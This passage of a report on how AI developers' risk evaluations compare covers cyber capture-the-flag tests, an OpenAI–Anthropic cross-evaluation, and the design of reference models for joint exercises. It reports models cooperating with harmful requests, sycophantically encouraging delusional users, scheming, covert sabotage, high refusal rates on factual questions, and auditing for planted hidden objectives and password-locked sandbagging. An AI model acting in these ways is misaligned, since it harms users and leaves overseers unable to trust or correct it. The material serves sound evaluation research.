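UK AISI led the other half of the third exercise, which examined how much an agent's score on cyberattack tasks depends on the tester's settings. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F. The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent has to break into a system or decode a message to find a hidden string. The Cybench set has 40 professional-level tasks, and the Intercode set has 79 tasks, which proved much easier.

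The three teams all began with ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a temperature of 0.7 and two main tools, the bash command line and the programming language Python. Higher temperatures make a model's output more random. Each team then changed different settings, one at a time.

| Setting | What the teams compared | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 2.5 million against 5 million tokens | Almost no additional successes |
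| Number of attempts | Up to ten per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off |
| Temperature | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest; Model F changed little |
| Tools | Without the Python tool or without the bash tools | Slight fall, but far more tokens used |
| Prompt, Intercode | Baseline against two alternatives | Model E: 67.5% against 62.0% and 62.8%; Model F: 56.5% against 55.6% and 50.8% |
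| Prompt, Cybench | Baseline against the same alternatives | Model E: 10.5% against 9.0% and 10.0%; Model F stayed near 8% |

The choice of benchmark affected scores more than any setting did. With the same baseline prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Both benchmarks measure ability to solve hacking puzzles, and a developer could reasonably choose either. Two developers could therefore use the same elicitation on the same model and report scores more than 50 percentage points apart. Each would need a threshold suited to its own benchmark for their verdicts to agree.

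To estimate the effect of the token budget without rerunning the tests at every limit, the teams recorded how many tokens each successful attempt had used, then counted how many would still have succeeded under smaller limits, from 10,000 tokens upwards. Most of the gains came before 1 million tokens. Model E hit the 2.5 million limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model tended to repeat itself and make no progress. Model F usually ended its failed attempts long before the limit.

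The number of attempts affects what a score means. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. If a model solves a task on 20% of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A tester interested in an attacker who can keep trying would count that as near-certain success, while one who averages over attempts would record 20%.

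In their detailed analysis of the cyber tests, Seah and colleagues attribute the fall in success at higher temperatures to Model E, but in the key findings at the end they attribute it to Model F, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. The labels in the key findings are probably swapped, because the charts' descriptions, the statistical model and the count of tool calls all point to Model E. The teams suspected that Model F was less sensitive to temperature because its other sampling settings already limited how varied its answers could be. In the other half of the exercise, South Korea's institute varied the temperature of a third model from 0 to 1 and found no significant change in how safely it behaved.

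Taking away a tool was a weaker test than it sounds, because Python and bash both stayed installed on the machine and the agent lost only its direct access to one of them. The models worked around this, for example by running bash commands from inside Python. But without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so a tester with a tight budget might have recorded far more failures than these teams did.

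Most of the settings had no statistically significant effect, which is compatible with the 2024 pilot's finding that small differences in method had large effects. The pilot's GSM8K gap came from unintended differences between teams that had set up their tests separately. In the cyber tests, the teams agreed on a baseline first, which made such differences less likely, and then measured the effect of deliberate, moderate changes. With only two models and wide confidence intervals, the cyber tests also had limited power to detect effects. Both models did so badly on Cybench that few changes could have lowered their scores much. Seah and colleagues warn that a token limit may matter more for more capable models.

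Each team varied different settings, so the exercise measures how sensitive a score is to the set-up, but not how much three institutes' results would have differed if each had tested the models in its own way.

Testers who share a faulty set-up can also agree on a score that is too low. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task required a file from the internet that the agent could not reach, and both models failed it on all ten attempts. In another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

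The network later renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and shifted its focus to guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, where members discussed evaluation tools and best practice, but doesn't mention a new joint test.

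### Two developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's public models. These tests check whether a model tends to behave in ways its developer or user would not want, such as deceiving people or helping with crimes. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public API, and each company relaxed some external safety filters for the other because the filters would have blocked many test prompts.

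Each company also ran its tests on its own models. The combined results covered six models and two sets of tests, and filled the empty cells for developers A and B in the earlier table.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's main method, an automated auditor. A version of Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, playing users in unusual or high-stakes situations, and another Claude model scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when the auditor had given them permissive instructions. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user,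 and in the worst cases models encouraged users who seemed delusional.

OpenAI (2025) tested the models in four areas. The Claude models were strongest at the instruction hierarchy, meaning they followed the system's instructions when a user tried to override them. They generally did less well than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. On hard factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. In the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least often overall.

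The two sets of tests overlap most on harmful requests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, o3 and o4-mini generally did better than the Claude models. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, o3 again did well, but Bowman and colleagues describe o4-mini as worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. o4-mini's standing therefore depends on the test, but the results don't contradict each other, since OpenAI's tests use tricks to get past a model's training and Anthropic's often need only a direct request.

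Changing the method could also change how models ranked within one company's results. Anthropic ran a second automated auditor, which mostly held short, single-turn conversations instead of long ones. In the long conversations, o3 had often matched or beaten the Claude models on misuse, but in the short ones it showed no advantage over them.

Both companies refused to make exact comparisons between their models because of problems that any shared exercise would face. OpenAI and Anthropic (Bowman and colleagues) both cite unequal access and deeper familiarity with their own models. Anthropic also had to leave out tests that require a model's private reasoning text, which it could not see for OpenAI's models, and it could not include o3-pro because its tools did not suit that model's interface. OpenAI left out tests based on developer messages, a layer of instructions that the two companies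 structure differently.

Some tests were harder for one company's models than for the other's. OpenAI's prompts for conflicts between system and user messages came from people who had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. OpenAI then replayed the same prompts on Claude, so the Claude models' good scores were partly to be expected. Anthropic's main test software presented tools as plain text, in a format built and optimised for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often by claiming to use a tool without doing so. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but most of the gap came from differences in how well the models could use Anthropic's tool set-up. That set-up did not carry a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

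Automated scoring added further uncertainty. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models matched o3 after the company accounted for errors by its automatic grader. Anthropic used Claude to score conversations, including Claude's own. The conversations did not identify the model being judged, except in rare cases where it named itself, but Claude could still have given higher scores to answers written in a style like its own. The network avoided this problem in its multilingual exercise by choosing a judge model from outside the families under test.

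Bowman and colleagues consider the absolute values of the scores meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, but they say that clear differences between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour. As with the banks' estimates for low-default loans, the ranking is more reliable than the absolute values. Anthropic's scores could therefore rank the six models on some behaviours but could not show whether any of them was too risky.

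Neither company set out to answer that question. OpenAI studied tendencies without full threat modelling, and Anthropic did not assess how likely a harmful opportunity was to arise or whether the model would succeed. Anthropic came closest to a verdict, stating that no model was "egregiously misaligned" and that its researchers were "somewhat concerned" about misuse and sycophancy with every model but o3. OpenAI gave no comparable overall judgement on the same six models. Neither company stated which capability thresholds the other's models would have crossed under its own policy, and the tests would not have been sufficient to determine this.

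The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance that either had badly misunderstood how to use the other's models, and a fuller exercise could do the same. Coordinating this closely took a lot of resources, though, and Bowman and colleagues expect it to remain a small part of Anthropic's work. They think openly releasing test materials is easier to scale. That would let more people run the same tests, but each company's interpretation of the results would stay as private as before.

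### From scores to risk verdicts

Testers of the same model do not necessarily produce comparable results. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, the US and UK institutes examined it together. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST, the US standards agency. Dividing the work this way is a sensible use of limited access because it lets the institutes test more in a short period. But it also reduces the overlap between their results, which is needed to compare their procedures.

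Separate assessments of open-weight models are also hard to compare. OpenAI's 2025 study of the worst-case risks of its own gpt-oss models included tests of rivals' open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US safety institute, has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied its own risk framework to models from many vendors. If such reports agreed, that would be some evidence for their findings, because the testers worked separately and were less likely to share a faulty task or a parsing error. Disagreements would be hard to interpret, because the testers may have used different model versions, tools and amounts of elicitation, and readers don't have the logs that allowed the three institutes to explain the gap on GSM8K. The testers also had different purposes, since OpenAI was deciding whether to release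 its own model and the US government was assessing a foreign competitor's.

The network's guidance cannot replace a joint exercise on risk verdicts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for third-party evaluators, covers tests that a program or model can grade. It does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, or how to interpret results. Developers rely on most of these when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

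The guidance recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way, but allows them to vary prompts and settings between models when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This distinction is useful for comparing models. An exercise that compares developers' procedures keeps the model fixed and should let scoring, among other things, vary once the organiser has removed plain errors.

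Testers with different scores may reach the same verdict or different ones, depending on where the threshold is set. If a policy had required stronger safeguards for any model scoring 80% or more on SQuAD 2.0, the US institute's 2024 score of 82.7% for Llama 3.1 405B would have triggered them, while the UK and Singapore scores would not. With a threshold of 70%, all three would have reached the same decision despite a spread of more than 9 points. Developers also set their own thresholds and choose their own safeguards, so their verdicts could differ more or less than their scores. None of these exercises asked participants to turn their scores into verdicts.

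## Choosing the reference systems

A bank supervisor can describe a test portfolio on paper, but the organiser of an AI exercise has to find or build the reference systems. This choice largely determines what the exercise can reveal. Nobody is known to have tested rules for making it on developers' risk verdicts. The criteria, example specification and sample set below are therefore inferences from the bank exercises and the joint tests, while the facts about particular models come from published sources.

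### What an item has to satisfy

Every participant needs equal access to the system, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not have in their 2025 cross-tests. Publishing a model's weights only partly solves this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in early November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 5.6 terabytes, according to the Chinese technology news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* from IT之家. Heavy compression reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes, but participants who compressed the model differently would be testing different systems. Renting it from a hosting company carries a similar risk, since *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that outside hosts may degrade a model's results. The organiser could host one copy for everyone and promise not to keep the participants' test questions.

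The version must also stay fixed until the last answer has been submitted. Open weights make this easy because the organiser can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them.

No participant should have made the reference model. The maker knows what went into the training data, has already tested the model and has a commercial interest in a low risk rating. This rules out more candidates than it might seem. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open-weight models, and TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* covers Meta's latest. Other participants can't learn everything the maker knows from the documentation, because none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full account of its training data. If Moonshot wanted to take part, the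 organiser could let it skip its own model and assess the rest.

The set should cover several risk areas. Developers' policies mostly deal with three, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, such as a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend or automating AI research. A model can be strong in one area and weak in another. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. On one of Moonshot's own cyber tests, the released version solved 81% of the problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

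Safe handling matters most for models that the organiser modifies. Sending participants weights that anyone can download adds no danger, but sending a version with its refusals removed could, so the organiser should keep that version on controlled machines with a short list of users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, took a comparable precaution with GLM-5.3, at first giving access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Even for a public model, some results may be hazardous in themselves, which limits what the organiser can publish.

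Finally, at least one participant's capability threshold should lie close to the model's abilities. This criterion is the hardest to meet.

### Why an easy item shows nothing

Developers A and B from the earlier example both treat a score of 50 or more as high risk, but B's procedure scores every model 20 points higher than A's does. The table shows what they would conclude about four possible shared models.

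| Score under A's procedure | Score under B's procedure | A's verdict | B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | Low | Low |
| 25 | 45 | Low | Low |
| 40 | 60 | Low | High |
| 70 | 90 | High | High |

Their verdicts differ only if the shared model scores at least 30 and less than 50 under A's procedure. On a model that scores 5, A and B agree, and so would two developers with identical procedures. Agreement is certain in both cases, so observing it gives no reason to believe one over the other. In the terms of probability theory, the likelihood ratio is

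P(agree | same procedure) / P(agree | different procedures) = 1 / 1 = 1,

and evidence with a ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind. A model that scores 70 is just as useless for comparing the developers' thresholds, although they might still disagree about which safeguards it needs.

The developers' verdicts differ over a range of scores as wide as the gap between their procedures, 20 points in this case. The organiser doesn't know beforehand where that range lies, so if the gap were 3 points, picking a model inside it would take luck. One remedy is to include a series of models of increasing ability and see where each developer's verdict changes from low to high.

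An easy reference system also cuts the assessment short. The Frontier Model Forum says that for models below the frontier, a simple comparison with earlier models can usually establish that they have not reached a threshold. A developer that stops there never runs its novice trials or examines safeguards, so the exercise doesn't test the steps that rely most on judgement. The 2024 pilot had a similar weakness at the other end of the scale, because its benchmarks were too easy to distinguish between current models.

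### Open-weight models and how far they trail

A current open-weight model meets most of the criteria. Participants can train it further to bring out hidden abilities, which a closed model's maker may not allow. It is also fairly cheap to test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main doubt is whether open-weight models are strong enough.

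Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the leading model with public weights at the end of November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, gave it 46 points in late October on version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. The best models with public weights at that point, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, and the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 but does not specify the version of the index.

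The best open model was 12 points behind the best closed one on version 5 of the index, up from 3 on the previous version. Part of the change may be because version 5 takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers, and developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Popularity is an even poorer guide for an organiser. On Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, the older Kimi K3 ranked 22nd at the end of November and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 27th, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), although their scores overlap within the margin of error.

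The gap between open-weight and closed models is easier to interpret in months. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla estimates a gap of 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can.

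UK AISI found a similar result for cyberattacks. It gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. This gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. UK AISI tested only cyber abilities, and it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their full abilities. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

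GLM-5.3 shows how much the estimate depends on the test. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, reports that it was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026.

### Are they strong enough?

A frontier developer may not be able to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro's risk is acceptable just by observing that it is weaker than the developer's own released models. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways in which such a comparison can show this. Either the model is weaker than one that the developer judged safe without safeguards, or it is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe and will get the same safeguards. Neither necessarily applies to an open-weight model, because users can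 remove its safeguards. A developer that relies on filters to make its own models safe would have to decide whether to release a model of this ability with no filters at all. This is a decision about risk thresholds, and developers might well decide differently.

Some open-weight models are probably close to a level that worries someone, at least on cyber. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. Moonshot left cyber data out of training. After GLM-5.3's release, Epoch AI found that the model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

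The evidence on biology is much weaker. In Moonshot's table of results, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 80.6% on a biology research benchmark, and the other five models score between 78.9% and 81.9%. Either the open models have caught up in this area, or the test no longer distinguishes between these models. An organiser would need better evidence before relying on an open-weight model for an item about biological weapons.

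Open-weight models are too weak to serve as references for abilities that only the newest closed models have. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its estimate of how far open models lag does not predict whether they will follow. Developers also make their hardest decisions about models they have not yet released. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3*, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot do. If so, the gap relevant to an exercise on release decisions is wider than any comparison of public models suggests.

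Items also age quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a model that is 8 points behind when the organiser picks it will be

8 + 14*t*

points behind after *t* years: 15 points after six months and 22 after a year. A gap of 22 points is about the distance between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026. The calculation is only a rough guide. Progress of 14 points a year would make 8 points worth nearly seven months, while Epoch AI measured a lag of four, perhaps because closed models advance in jumps.

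The strongest open-weight model on cyber changed several times in 2026, so an organiser that waited for a definitive one would never start. GLM-5.2 was the strongest in June. Kimi K3 then outperformed it in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. By mid-October, GLM-5.3 led on Epoch AI's index, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it in Moonshot's own tests.

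A model's age matters less than these figures suggest if a developer's threshold is fixed, since the weights don't change and neither does their distance from the threshold. It matters more if the developer measures risk relative to whatever else is available. The organiser could therefore keep one old model in every round. Any change in a developer's verdict on it would come from the developer's procedure or the world around the model, since the model itself would be the same.

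### Older closed models

Another option is a closed model that participants reach through its maker's interface. If UK AISI's estimate is right, a closed model more than about half a year old is no better at cyberattacks than the best open-weight one, so greater ability is not a good reason to choose it. Its advantage is that it comes with filters, account checks and monitoring that users can't switch off. Participants can try to get past these safeguards, which makes this the most realistic way to compare how developers judge them. The maker has often published its own risk determination too, which the organiser could compare with the others even if the maker didn't take part in this item.

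Using a closed-weight model as a reference has several drawbacks. The maker has to agree, and it is probably one of the developers the organiser wants as participants. It can update or withdraw the model during the exercise. Participants cannot inspect the weights, and they can train the model further only if the maker offers that service. The published verdict could sway participants who have read it. The organiser should ask for a written commitment to keep the model and its filters unchanged until the exercise ends, and for a second connection with the filters off.

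### Models with a planted trait

Nobody knows what the right answer is when assessing an open-weight or closed model. An organiser can get around this by training a model to have a particular trait and not telling the participants what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, then asked four teams that knew nothing about its training to look for anything worrying and find the cause. Three teams found the hidden aim. The fourth, which did not, could use the model only through an interface, while the others could also examine its weights and training data.

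The result comes from four teams and one model, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors in general would succeed. It does suggest that the access an organiser grants can affect the result as much as the auditors' skill does, so every participant in a shared exercise should get the same access.

The organiser could hide an ability instead of an aim, for example by training a model to do badly on a harmless set of science problems unless the prompt contains a password. The organiser would know the model's full score, and each participant's result would show how much of it their elicitation had recovered. Only this kind of item can show that every participant underestimated a model by the same amount.

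An organiser that has planted a hidden aim in a reference model knows that the aim exists, but not how much risk it creates or whether a developer should refuse to release the model. A trait trained in on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that emerges by accident. The model can be used this way only once, because participants will look for the same trait next time. Participants who expect a trick may also search harder than they do in their ordinary work.

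### Paper cases

A paper case is a written description of a system with fixed test results. Participants read the description, apply their own thresholds and state their risk determination without running any tests. This is the closest AI equivalent of a hypothetical portfolio, because everyone receives the same complete specification and only their assessments of it can differ. Disagreements between developers on a paper case therefore cannot come from differences in elicitation.

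Paper cases also avoid the lag, since the organiser can describe a system more capable than any open-weight model, or one that does not exist. They involve no dangerous model and require little beyond the participants' time. The organiser can also change one fact at a time. For example, every participant could assess two versions of a case, one in which novices' success rate in a harmless laboratory exercise rises from 10% to 25% with a model's help, and one in which it rises to 40%. A developer that calls the first acceptable and the second unacceptable has a threshold between 25% and 40%, even if its published policy has no number.

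Deciding which results to include is difficult. Developers use different tests, and their thresholds often refer to those tests, so a participant may reasonably reply that the file lacks what it needs. The organiser could prepare a larger set of results, release each one on request, and record who asked for what. The requests would also show what evidence each developer considers necessary. Staff may also judge an imaginary model more strictly than they would judge a real one a week before launch, because the verdict has no commercial consequences.

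The four kinds of item complement each other, as the table shows.

| Kind of item | Tests elicitation | Tests judgement about safeguards | Known true answer | Can represent the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Yes, including further training | Only safeguards that the organiser adds | No | Partly, with a lag of months |
| Older closed model | Limited by the interface | Yes, with real ones | No | Partly |
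| Planted trait | Yes | Hardly | Yes, about the trait | Depends on the model used |
| Paper case | No | Yes, on paper | No | Yes |

### Specifying everything around the model

A reference system includes settings as well as weights, and the settings can change a result considerably. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest reasoning effort and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between the best open model and the best closed model on the same index.

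Published results for models with the same name differ for less obvious reasons, too. Moonshot and Artificial Analysis both report scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for agents. Moonshot's scores are 4 to 5 points higher for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the ranking is the same. On HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 65.8% to 60.9% in Moonshot's results, but Claude leads by 68% to 64% in Artificial Analysis's. The two testers may have used different versions, settings or software.

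The organiser must state each reference system's tools, safeguards, users and scale of release, because these affect its risk. A model that gives a novice slightly better help with a dangerous task poses much less risk to the public as a research prototype with fifty approved users than as a free app with millions. If the organiser leaves these details out, each participant will assume different ones, and their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to how they assess risk.

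The organiser should leave elicitation, test methods, thresholds and the choice of baseline to each developer, because these are part of the developer's own procedure. It should fix a release date and a list of the other models that exist on that date, because participants need these facts to choose a baseline.

If a reference model is already public, the organiser has to ask participants to assume that it has not yet been released. Otherwise, a developer whose baseline includes existing models could correctly conclude that releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, adds no risk, because anyone can already download it. The specification below is an invented example that includes this rule.

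| Part | What every participant receives |
|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the weights that Moonshot AI published in November 2026, uncompressed, with a checksum |
| Hosting | One copy on the organiser's servers, which do not store participants' questions |
| User settings | Any level of reasoning effort; up to one million tokens per conversation |
| Tools | Web search, plus Python and a command line on an isolated virtual machine |
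| Safeguards | The model's own refusals and a filter that blocks questions and answers about weapons and cyberattacks; participants get one connection with the filter on and one with it off |
| Users | Any adult, through a free chat service or a paid programming interface, with no identity check; users cannot train the model further |
| Scale | Ten million users a month, worldwide |
| Protection of the weights | Secure against ordinary criminals, but not against a state's intelligence service |
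| Date and surroundings | Release on 1 February 2027; all other models public on 1 December 2026 are available; Kimi K3.1 Pro and its derivatives are not |
| Documents | The maker's published test results and the filter's measured error rates |
| Questions | For biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour: which thresholds does the system cross, which further safeguards does it need, and what risk remains? |
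| Participant's choice | Threat scenarios, tests, elicitation (including further training), baseline and thresholds |

Each line prevents a possible misunderstanding. According to the line on users, for example, they can't train the model further, but participants may do so if that is how they estimate a model's full ability. One purpose of the exercise is to find out whether participants then count this ability as a risk, given that users can't reach it without stealing the weights.

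### A sample set

Six items would cover the main sources of disagreement without overwhelming the participants. Items 1 and 2 use the same model, so each developer needs to run most of its ability tests only once for both.

| Item | Contents | What it is there to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro as specified above, with a filter and private weights | Differences in the whole procedure, from tests to verdict, on a system that resembles a commercial product |
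| 2 | The same model with public weights and no filter | How much credit each developer gives to safeguards and limited access, by comparison with item 1 |
| 3 | GLM-5.3 with hacking tools on an isolated network | Differences in elicitation on cyber tasks, where an open-weight model is probably close to some developers' thresholds |
| 4 | A closed model about six months old, with its real filters, whose maker skips this item | How developers test and judge safeguards that they did not build and cannot fully inspect |
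| 5 | A model with a planted aim and a password-protected ability on harmless problems | Missed traits and weak elicitation, checked against a known answer |
| 6 | Two versions of a paper case about a model stronger than any open-weight one, which differ only in how much they help novices with a biological task | Where each developer draws the line at the frontier, without any effect from its tests |

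Item 2 is the best one to repeat in later rounds, because its weights will remain available and no company can switch it off. The organiser would replace items 1 and 3 when stronger open-weight models appear and build a new item 5 each time. If the budget allows only two items, items 1 and 6 would better separate disagreement about measurement from disagreement about judgement than two open-weight models would. A pilot could begin with item 6 alone, which needs no computing power or access agreements.

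## Applying a developer's procedure to a model it did not build

Developers designed their risk assessment procedures for models they train, host and sell. When they assess a reference system such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, some steps do not apply, and each company states its conclusion in its own categories. The risk from chemical and biological weapons is a useful example of both problems, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all assess it and publish at least part of their method. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a drawback of letting developers choose how to argue for safety is that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

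### How four developers judge the same risk

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage and to use it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team could use the model to design and release a new agent with consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19, instead of having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

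Anthropic runs automated tests for each threshold. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 lists two for CB-2: designing RNA sequences, and predicting which altered versions of a virus shell commonly used in gene therapy will still package their genetic cargo. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the group MCNAIR, found that most of the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 comes from red-teaming rather than automated tests. Experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance fell short. Different experts might have judged the same answers differently.

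Specialists at Anthropic draft the assessment and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve it.

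The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the determinations, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,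 that the company was revising the framework, so these rules may soon change.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind began by looking for scenarios in which the model could give attackers meaningful help leading to "additional expected harm at a severe scale". It drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's own judgement. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company calls the resulting harm estimates highly uncertain because little historical data exists, but it still uses them to decide which scenarios matter most. The procedure described in Google DeepMind (2025) includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

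Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta rates a model's risk before and after safeguards. In July 2026, it stated in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* that it could not rule out that the model without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It judged that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model.

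The companies handle unclear evidence in different ways. Meta counted "cannot rule out" as reaching its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model, and after more testing it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The three cases concern different risks, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that one company could decide a threshold was reached when another, with equally doubtful evidence, would decide it was not.

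### Categories that do not line up

The table sets the companies' categories side by side.

| Category | What the model must make possible | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Maintains filters, access controls, red-teaming and protection of the weights |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team develops a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | Applies protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses |
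| OpenAI High | Novices create known threats | Holds the model back until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model produces a threat without human intervention | Requires sufficient safeguards during development too |
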